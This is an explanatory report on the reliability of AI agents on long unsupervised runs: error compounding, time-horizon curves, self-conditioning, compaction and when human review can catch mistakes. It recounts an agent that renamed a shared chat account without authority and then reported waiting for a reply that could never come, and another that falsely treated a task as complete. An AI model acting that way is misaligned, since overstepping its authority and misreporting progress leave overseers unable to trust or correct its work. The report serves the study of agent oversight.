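# Reliability of AI agents on long unsupervised runs: how small errors compound and what review misses

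## What it means to leave an agent running alone

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools and uses the result of each action to choose the next. The tools can be a web browser, a command line, a code editor or a company's chat system. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question and waits for another, an agent receives a task, such as repairing a bug or filling in a tax form, and keeps acting until it finishes, gives up or uses up its budget. Some agents now do this for hours with nobody watching. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a set-up of three agents (a planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator) that built complete applications in coding sessions lasting several hours.

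Anyone who starts an unsupervised run has to decide how long the agent may work alone and, later, how far to trust the result. A person using a chatbot normally reads each answer before acting on it. In an unsupervised run, the agent acts on its own intermediate results, so a mistake in the first ten minutes can affect all the later work. The mistake may be hard to find by the end, and some of its effects, such as an email to a customer, can't be undone. Some of the terms for discussing these problems are new, and others are decades old and come from the engineering of fault-tolerant computers.

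### The agent loop

An agent is built around a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent, as the core logic that coordinates the user, the model and the tools. A typical example is the loop in OpenHands, an open-source agent that Xu, Song and colleagues tested on office work in *TheAgentCompany* (2024). On each pass, the model receives, as text, the history of the run and the latest *observation*, which is whatever the last action produced. It responds with the next action, which can be a shell command, a piece of Python code or a click in a browser. Software outside the model carries out the action and adds the result to the history, and the loop repeats. One decision and the resulting action make one *step*. Xu and colleagues count each call to the model as a step, and the best-performing model in their tests took about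 27 steps per task.

The model itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that runs the loop, calls the tools, keeps the records and handles retries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent, and OpenAI uses "agent" and "harness" almost interchangeably. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates them. The distinction is useful because, as the survey reports as a recurring finding, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A reliability figure for a model therefore means little unless the reader knows which harness the model ran in.

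The *trajectory* is the ordered record of every action and observation in a run. Wang and colleagues write it as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂, …, where a is an action, o is the observation that followed, and x is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that moment. A log file contains the actions and observations, but the states are only partly visible, both to the agent and to anyone who reads the log afterwards. For example, a spreadsheet can contain a wrong figure for hours before it appears in any observation.

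A model has no record of earlier steps except the text that the harness sends it, so that text grows with the run. It must fit in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. OpenAI points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which can fill the window before the job is done. One remedy is *compaction*, in which the model summarizes the earlier part of its context and the summary replaces the original. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* presents this as a way to maintain continuity on long tasks. Harnesses can also clear old tool results from the context or let the agent save notes outside it. Anthropic treats these as separate techniques that suit different parts of the work.

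A summary made during compaction may drop a constraint or, in an example from Wang and colleagues, turn "not checked" into "verified". The agent then works from the summary, but the full log on disk may still hold the original, so a reviewer who reads the log can see information the agent no longer had.

A larger context window does not make a long task reliable. Chen and colleagues treat three things as logically independent: the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to, and the persistence of information between sessions. Models also behave differently near the context limit. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context filled, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Such fixes assume the model has a particular limitation, which a newer model may not have.

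### Three lengths of a run

A run can be long in steps, in elapsed hours, or in the time a human expert would need for the same task. A run that is long by one of these measures is often not long by another.

The number of steps matters because an agent can make a mistake at each one. It depends on how the run goes as well as on the task. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A high count may therefore be a sign of trouble rather than of a demanding task. Clock time depends on the speed of the model and its tools, and on waiting. An agent can spend an hour waiting for a slow test while taking almost no steps.

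The time a human expert needs for a task is a rough measure of its difficulty, but a poor guide to how long an agent will take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. A series of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could divide them up.

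The *time horizon* of an agent is the length of task it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the prediction comes from a curve fitted to test results. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours therefore has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run, as METR states explicitly. The agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours, and it can also run all night and fail.

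### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday speech, people use *failure*, *error* and *fault* more or less interchangeably, but engineers of dependable computers distinguish between them. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, gives the classic definitions. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so identifying one involves judgment. For an agent, a failure is a task not done as specified. An error is something wrong in the files, the databases or the agent's own context, and a fault is the bad decision, misread page or defective instruction that caused it.

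An error does not always become a failure. The agent may notice that it sent a badly formed command and correct it, a later action may overwrite a wrong value, or the job may never need that value. An agent can also reach the right answer and still fail, for example by disclosing a confidential file along the way, because a specification covers more than the outcome. Wang and colleagues give it four parts: the outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent has authority to take, and the budget.

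A *silent error* is one that raises no alarm, so the run continues on top of it. Avižienis and colleagues call an undetected error "latent" and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. If a command crashes, the agent receives the error message as its next observation and can respond to it, but if a search returns last year's price in the right format, nothing marks the price as wrong. Conventional integrity checks are little help because they confirm that a stored item is intact, and Wang and colleagues observe that in an agent an intact item can still be wrong because of where it came from or what it means. They cite Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment with deliberately broken tools in which agents reported open error messages 91% of the time and wrong values that looked reasonable 59% of the time.

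### When someone can look

A person or a checking program can review an agent's work before each action, at intervals during the run, or after the end.

When review happens before an action, the harness holds the proposed command until a person or a rule approves it. Only then can a reviewer prevent an effect outright, but the reviewer sees just the proposal and has to guess its result. Review at intervals shows a stretch of the trajectory along with its results. It comes too late to prevent the actions in that stretch, but it can still stop later actions that would build on them.

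*Delayed review* takes place after the run, or a long part of it, has finished. The whole record is then available if the harness kept it, but it is useful only if somebody reads it. By that point, everything the agent did has already taken effect. How much can be repaired depends on what the agent touched. For example, an engineer can reset a test database but can't unsend a message.

Most agents in commercial use have taken few steps between interventions. Wang and colleagues report that *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2026) studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention.

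### The renamed account

Xu and colleagues tested their agents in a simulated company. It has internal websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat, and its employees are language models, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. In one task, the agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over chat where a certain code repository is, then clone (copy) the repository and start a server. Wang and colleagues open their study of 95 failed runs with a released record of an agent attempting this task.

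The agent, logged into the chat as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing cloned and the account still renamed. Xu and colleagues appear to cite this episode as an example of an agent inventing a shortcut when it could not find the right person, though they say it renamed "another user". Agents have improved a great deal since those tests, in which the best model completed 30% of 175 tasks. The run shows how such a failure can unfold, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen now.

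Its log holds 201 events, including 98 agent actions, and covers 22 minutes. Xu and colleagues did not time people on their tasks, so we don't know how long a person would have needed. The damage came from the renaming and the misdirected message, the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent's own workspace.

Wang and colleagues locate the fault in the agent's deliberation, when it chose to rename an account instead of searching the directory for Alex. This left a false identity record in the chat system, which the whole company shares. Once the message had gone to the wrong person, the agent's context also contained a false statement, that Alex Turner had received the question. The run plainly failed at the end, with no repository and no server, but an earlier failure is easier to miss. The task gave the agent no authority to alter the user directory, so the run had already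 broken its specification when the agent changed the name, and would have done so even if the server had started.

The chat software accepted both errors, the new name and the message, without a warning, and the run continued. According to Wang and colleagues, two observations in the log showed evidence of the errors, but the agent did not act on them and nothing else was checking.

A person approving each action would have seen a request to rename a user account during a task about cloning code, and would probably have refused it. A check after every twenty actions would have come too late to prevent the rename, but the first check would have found the agent about three turns into its final 81-turn wait for Alex to reply. The reviewer could then have seen why Alex was not answering by looking at the recipient of the message. Someone reading the full log after the run could have worked out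 the same things, but would have had to restore the account separately, because returning the agent to an earlier saved state does not undo changes in the chat system.

Someone who read only the final message would have seen an agent waiting for Alex Turner to reply. The message shows that the job is unfinished, but it wrongly suggests that a slow colleague is the cause and gives no hint of the renamed account. The obvious next steps, reminding Alex or restarting the task, would leave the false record in place. Other runs end with less warning. In another of the company's tasks, an agent asked Alex whom on the team to introduce itself to next and was given the name Chen Xinyi. It never contacted her and treated the task as complete.

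## Estimating the chance that a long run succeeds

The run with the renamed account contained 98 actions, and one bad decision ruined it. The simplest estimate of how often this happens treats every step as a separate chance to fail. If each step goes right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would then succeed on 90% of 10-step runs and 37% of 100-step runs.

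### Success without recovery

The same formula gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this length H. They set pᴴ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds of success (s = 0.5), H is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%. When p is close to 1, the even-odds length is roughly 0.69 divided by the step error rate, so a tenth of the errors allows ten times the length. A higher chance of success requires a much lower error rate. For a 500-step run to succeed 99% of the time, the agent can average only about one error in 50,000 steps.

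People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, presented the pessimistic one in March 2023 at a debate at New York University, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. LeCun argued that if any given token has a chance e of leading the text away from every correct answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun (2024) used the formula again in slides for a talk at Harvard and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, a trade news site, he was still making the argument in September 2025.

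Sinha and colleagues emphasize that, by the same formula, a tiny gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the runs a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds 624 steps to the length at which a run has even odds of success. In one of their tests, models had to look up a list of numbers in a dictionary and add them all in a single response, with each lookup and addition counting as a step. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. If the formula holds, those lengths correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps and one in 1,940. A test of single steps would score the two models at 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference few readers would notice.

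Both conclusions assume that step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these are simplifications, and their experiments contradict the first assumption. Accuracy per turn fell as runs went on, partly because models make more mistakes once their context contains earlier ones. In a 2024 interview discussed in Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun also conceded that independence is a strong assumption. A 2026 reply to LeCun, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes systems in which a verifier guides the model. Many errors in such a system may be recoverable, and the formula does not account for recovery.

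### Errors that someone repairs

Recovery is easy to add. Let e be the step error rate, and let c be the share of errors that the agent, or a check around it, finds and repairs before they do harm. Each step then leaves a lasting error with probability e(1 − c), and the run succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent with an error rate of 1% per step makes five errors on average in a 500-step run. Its chance of success depends almost entirely on how many of those errors go uncorrected.

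| Share of errors repaired (c) | Lasting errors, on average | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% |

An agent that repairs half of its errors is still very unlikely to complete the run successfully, and most of the benefit comes at high repair rates. By this formula, an agent that errs on 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of those errors is as reliable as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. A buyer can therefore learn little about an agent's reliability on long runs from its step error rate alone.

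The share of errors an agent repairs, c, is hard to measure and varies with the kind of error. In Kraishan's broken-tool experiment, agents reported 91% of loud errors and 59% of silent ones. An agent that repaired errors at those rates would complete the 500-step run 64% of the time if all its errors were loud and 13% of the time if all were silent. Real repair rates are probably lower, because an agent can report an error and still fail to fix it.

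The formula also ignores that checking uses resources and can go wrong. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn, the Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but they filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

A less obvious problem is that the formula uses one error rate for every run. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but without any repair it completes 50% of its 500-step runs, not the 0.7% the formula predicts. The same number of errors ruins far fewer runs when they are concentrated in the hard jobs. When error rates vary between jobs, using the average therefore underestimates the chance that a long run succeeds,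 sometimes by a wide margin.

### From steps to human hours

For most real jobs, nobody knows the chance p that a step succeeds, and the number of steps n depends on how the run goes. An estimate can start instead from METR's test results, which show how often an agent succeeds on tasks that take a human expert a given time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the formula pⁿ to these results, with minutes of human working time in place of steps.

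Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, borrowed the idea of a *hazard rate* from survival analysis. It is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given success so far. He proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant, so that each minute of human work carries the same risk. Success then declines exponentially with task length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If T₅₀ is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

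S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an eight-hour horizon, meaning a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, has a 25% chance of completing two such tasks in a row. Dividing a task into pieces does not change the total risk, so six ten-minute pieces carry the same risk as one hour-long piece.

On Ord's exponential curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged by eye that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the pattern was real, he argued, it suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at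 recovering from mistakes.

The human data fit a constant hazard less well. People in METR's tests had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate at 6% for twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier failures. He also gave a more mundane explanation, that the graph combined people of different ability.

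### A curve that flattens

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds one number to Ord's. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The extra number k is called the *shape*. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Hamilton's estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

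On 4 February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate after all. He changed his mind because the extra parameter in the fitted curve, k, was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

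METR itself uses a third curve, the log-logistic, in which S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β) and β sets how steeply success falls with length. On this curve, the horizon for any success rate p is T₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), as Alexander Barry explains in a March 2026 research note for METR. The table compares the three curves for an agent with the same 50% horizon, with β set to 1, a round figure close to the fitted values for several early models.

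| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull (k = 0.6) | Log-logistic (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at half the 50% horizon | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% horizon, as a fraction of the 50% horizon | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| 99% horizon, as a fraction of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/99 |

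A lower k raises the estimated chance of success on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. For tasks between half and twice as long as the 50% horizon, the curves' estimates differ by at most ten percentage points. The curves differ much more on the 99% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about ten minutes with a constant hazard, seven minutes with the log-logistic curve, and 37 seconds with the Weibull.

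### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

This disagreement matters because much useful work needs 99% reliability or better. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from the fitted Weibull curve is one twentieth of the log-logistic figure. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

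The curves agree in the middle, where data are plentiful, and separate in the tails, where data are scarce. More testing could help in principle, but METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, all very short, and that such short tasks are hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter more, because if one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

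Failures on easy tasks already distort the published horizons. Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The log-logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% later and 80% earlier. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

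Barry also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, even for the shortest tasks. He took the idea from research on human reliability, where estimated failure rates on trivial tasks range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. With this cap, the 99% horizon in the last column of the table halves, from 1/99 to 1/198 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a cap just below 99% has no 99% horizon.

Even the 80% horizons may be less reliable than they look. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were wrong by an order of magnitude. The curves above show the average over all tasks of a given length, which may not describe any single task if the tasks differ a lot.

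### Always, never and sometimes

Tasks of similar length differ a lot in how reliably an agent completes them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks every time, never solved another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

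If each run of these tasks had been a coin flip, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. Other models show a similar pattern to GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all runs by the same model on the same task had the same result. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and only task length mattered. The curve therefore declines largely because agents can do fewer of the longer tasks, rather than because a longer run gives more chances for random failure.

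This changes the value of a second attempt. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent has a 50% chance of solving each "sometimes" task on any attempt. If it has solved a task near its horizon once, it then has an 83% chance of solving it again. If it has failed once, its chance on the next attempt is only 17%. A user who read the 50% horizon as a 50% chance on every attempt would expect 50% in both cases and waste money on retries.

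The mixture of tasks also undermines the evidence for a falling hazard. Consider an agent whose hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It would succeed on 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, 58% success at one hour would imply 34% at two hours and 12% at four. The pooled success rate falls more slowly because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from those with the 8-hour half-life.

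Ord had raised the possibility, in a footnote to his 2025 paper, that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards could look like a falling hazard. Zhao proves that every log-logistic curve with β no greater than 1, and every Weibull curve with k no greater than 1, could come from such a mixture. In one simulation with a constant hazard within each task, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than most of the values that convinced Ord that hazards fall. A k of 0.6 can therefore describe success across tasks of different lengths reasonably well, but it is not evidence that an agent four hours into a job has become less likely to fail in the fifth hour.

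Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, because their agreement shows how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to separate differences between tasks from changes in the hazard within a task in METR's data, and found no sign that the hazard falls within tasks. For some of the stronger agents, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. This held for all five in METR's older data set and for three of the five that could be checked in the newer one, when Zhao compared only runs from different batches.

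Even that result assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work would be as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with chains of simple arithmetic. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are very different from agent work, but the experiment shows that a long task can be harder from its first step. Data on final results alone usually can't distinguish this extra difficulty from a hazard that rises during the task.

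Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Ord's rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success can't hold between 2 and 30 minutes, because doubling the length there adds almost no difficulty.

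### Length as a rating of difficulty

Longer tasks may simply be more likely to contain something very hard. Jacob Hilton develops this idea in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A Bradley–Terry score is a rating, like those used for chess players, in which the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their scores. Hilton treats the agent and the task as the two players.

In his model, a task has n random values, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the agent has m. The agent succeeds if its highest value exceeds the task's highest. Each of the m + n values is equally likely to be the largest, so the agent succeeds with probability m/(m + n). If n is proportional to the time the task takes a human, the result is exactly METR's log-logistic curve with β equal to 1.

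That prediction can be compared with METR's early fits, in which β for the AI models ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, and was 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For humans it was 0.56. Hilton points out that errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curve, which could explain why most of the values are a little below 1.

Hilton's model fits METR's finding that agents tend to succeed at a task either every time or never better than coin flips do, but it still predicts too little agreement between runs. If the task's random draws stay the same across runs and the agent's are new each time, six runs of a task at the horizon would all have the same result 29% of the time, compared with 3% for coin flips and roughly two thirds for GPT-5. Tasks apparently differ more than the model assumes, perhaps because an agent that lacks a skill lacks it in every run.

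Hilton acknowledges that a constant hazard ignores recovery from small errors, and that his own account ignores failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that the constant hazard was a first approximation and that he expected something better to replace it. He suggested modelling a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the agent must pass. This model produces Ord's curve when the challenges are equally hard, and comes close to Hilton's idea when one is much harder than the rest. Hilton thought the data were too noisy to fit such a combination.

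If risk builds up with the length of a run, it helps to divide the job into short pieces and check each one. If the hardest part decides the outcome, dividing the job doesn't make that part easier, so it makes more sense to have the agent attempt that part first.

### Using a published horizon

A published 50% horizon gives rough odds for tasks of similar length and kind. If an agent has a 4-hour horizon and a software task would take an expert 8 hours, the table gives a 25% to 35% chance of success. But in January 2026 METR warned that its error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction and were getting worse for the newest models. The agent's true horizon could therefore be as short as 2 hours or as long as 8, which widens the range to between 6% and 50%. For a one-hour task, the same calculation gives 63% to 92%. These figures are only precise enough to distinguish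 a sensible attempt from one that is unlikely to succeed.

Estimates from the curve of success rate against task length are for a task when the user knows only its length. Someone who has seen the agent handle the same kind of task ten times has better evidence than the curve. Expected successes can be added across separate tasks, so ten tasks at 80% each should give about eight successes on average. The chance that all ten succeed is 11% only if the failures are independent. If the tasks are much alike, the agent may well succeed or fail on nearly all of them together.

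The horizon does not carry over to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight, so a 4-hour horizon for software would correspond to about 2 to 6 minutes there. The step error rate also cannot be calculated from the horizon without knowing how many steps the tasks take. A 50% success rate on 4-hour tasks is consistent with a lasting error on 1% of steps if the agent needs 69 steps, and on 0.1% if it needs 693.

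A reader also can't use a horizon to update the odds halfway through a run. If the hazard is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours that has correctly completed the first half of an 8-hour task has even odds of completing the rest. Its odds are better if the hazard falls over time and worse if it rises, and METR's data do not show which of these is right. The calculation also assumes that the first half is correct. If the agent has made a silent error, neither the agent nor the person waiting for the result knows that this assumption is false.

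## How one mistake leads to more mistakes

The formula pⁿ assumes that steps are independent, but in a real run later steps depend on earlier ones. A mistake can make further mistakes more likely, and so can a very long history or a poor summary of it.

An error can lower the odds of success by leading to others only because agents repair many of their errors. If they never repaired any, the first error would ruin the run and later ones would make no difference. A repaired error can leave a record in the context that contributes to new errors, and an unrepaired one can spread into otherwise sound work.

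### Errors that stay in the context

*Self-conditioning* is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues measured it with a turn-by-turn version of their dictionary task. On each turn, the model received one word, added that word's number to a running total and gave the new total, with no written reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right.

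A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Earlier mistakes therefore didn't count against later turns, but accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start because the context was longer. It fell further as the share of errors rose.

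Larger models solved only the first problem. With a clean history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

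Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the models tested. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a clean one. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning had trained the thinking models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. Another is that the set-up deleted their reasoning after each turn, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

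Later work shows that reasoning models are also affected. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them problems, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. On competition mathematics, the accuracy of most of the open models fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of ten problems. The leading commercial models lost much less, with GPT-5 going from 89% to 88% on that set and from 88% to 82% on another. Labelling the solution as wrong did not eliminate the drop. In an arithmetic puzzle, solutions written after seeing a wrong one were more similar to it in structure than solutions written from scratch.

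The two experiments may differ because the old mistakes mattered more to the next step in one than in the other. A model keeping a running total needs only the latest figure, not the other 98 answers, whereas a failed attempt at a problem is directly relevant to the next attempt. Agents are often in the second situation because they retry things that did not work.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's earlier errors have a real but modest effect on the rest of its run. The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the small model Qwen3-8B completed 40% of tasks when it made no invalid action, and 7% when invalid actions and the resulting error messages filled at least 40% of the history. But harder tasks cause more errors and are completed less often anyway, so this gap is weak evidence for the effect of the error messages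 themselves. To measure that effect, the researchers interrupted unfinished runs, inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house, and let the runs continue with the same number of actions left. In matched runs, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

The failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did. Three failed actions lowered it by 8 to 9 points in total, but the neutral text alone lowered it by almost 6. Most of the large gap in ordinary runs probably has other causes, such as task difficulty.

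Small models may become more likely to repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) attributes this to the text of the failed command rather than to the error message. When the message quoted the command, as Python's error reports do by default, the models were about twice as likely to repeat it, and the effect grew sharply after a second failure. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports something similar for multiple-choice questions. When researchers placed randomly chosen wrong answers in the context, more than 75% of the models' mistakes repeated those answers, and the models became more confident.

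It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that deciding which steps were correct in such runs is subjective.

### How much harm length does by itself

Measurements of the harm from a long context vary a lot. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded puzzles with unrelated ones, increasing the prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither difference was statistically significant. *No Reset* (2026) found larger losses when agents worked through a sequence of software tasks in one continuous session. When the session kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, scores fell by 4.3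 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. The results may differ because unrelated puzzles are easier to disregard than a record of similar work.

Extra text can also make a model fail at one part of a task while barely affecting the rest. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, adding two numbers in each and keeping count of the records. Without extra text, it never miscounted in 20 runs (8,000 steps). When a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, it lost count in every run, though its additions were about as accurate as before. Each addition depended only on the current record, but the model had to carry the count from one step to the next.

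Long tasks also contain more steps that depend on each other, and this may matter more than the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of steps and the amount of text separately, in tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with an ordinary history, 33% with a padded one, and 50% with a compressed one. Padding lowered success overall, but only compression made it fall faster as the number of steps grew.

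*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on repairing web applications in which some repairs depended on others. The average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1% as the depth of dependent repairs rose from one to eight. Prompts roughly doubled in length over that range, but scores also fell with depth among runs with prompts of similar length.

If a model had an 83.4% chance of getting each repair right, independently of the others, it would get eight in a row right 23.4% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed score. The match may be partly luck, since the average covers different models and tasks. Still, independent errors can produce a steep decline on longer tasks, so such a decline does not prove that errors are causing more errors.

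### What a summary leaves out

Compaction keeps the context short, but it can remove something the agent needs. After a compaction, Codex shows a warning that long threads and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most other popular agents summarize their history in the same way.

A summary meant to keep the task moving is likely to preserve the current subtask and omit an instruction that hasn't come up for a while. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with nine scenarios. In each, the agent gets a rule, such as never to send email outside the company, and then does a series of harmless tasks. The harness then summarizes the history, and a user asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call breaks the rule. Chen ran seven models through every scenario three times.

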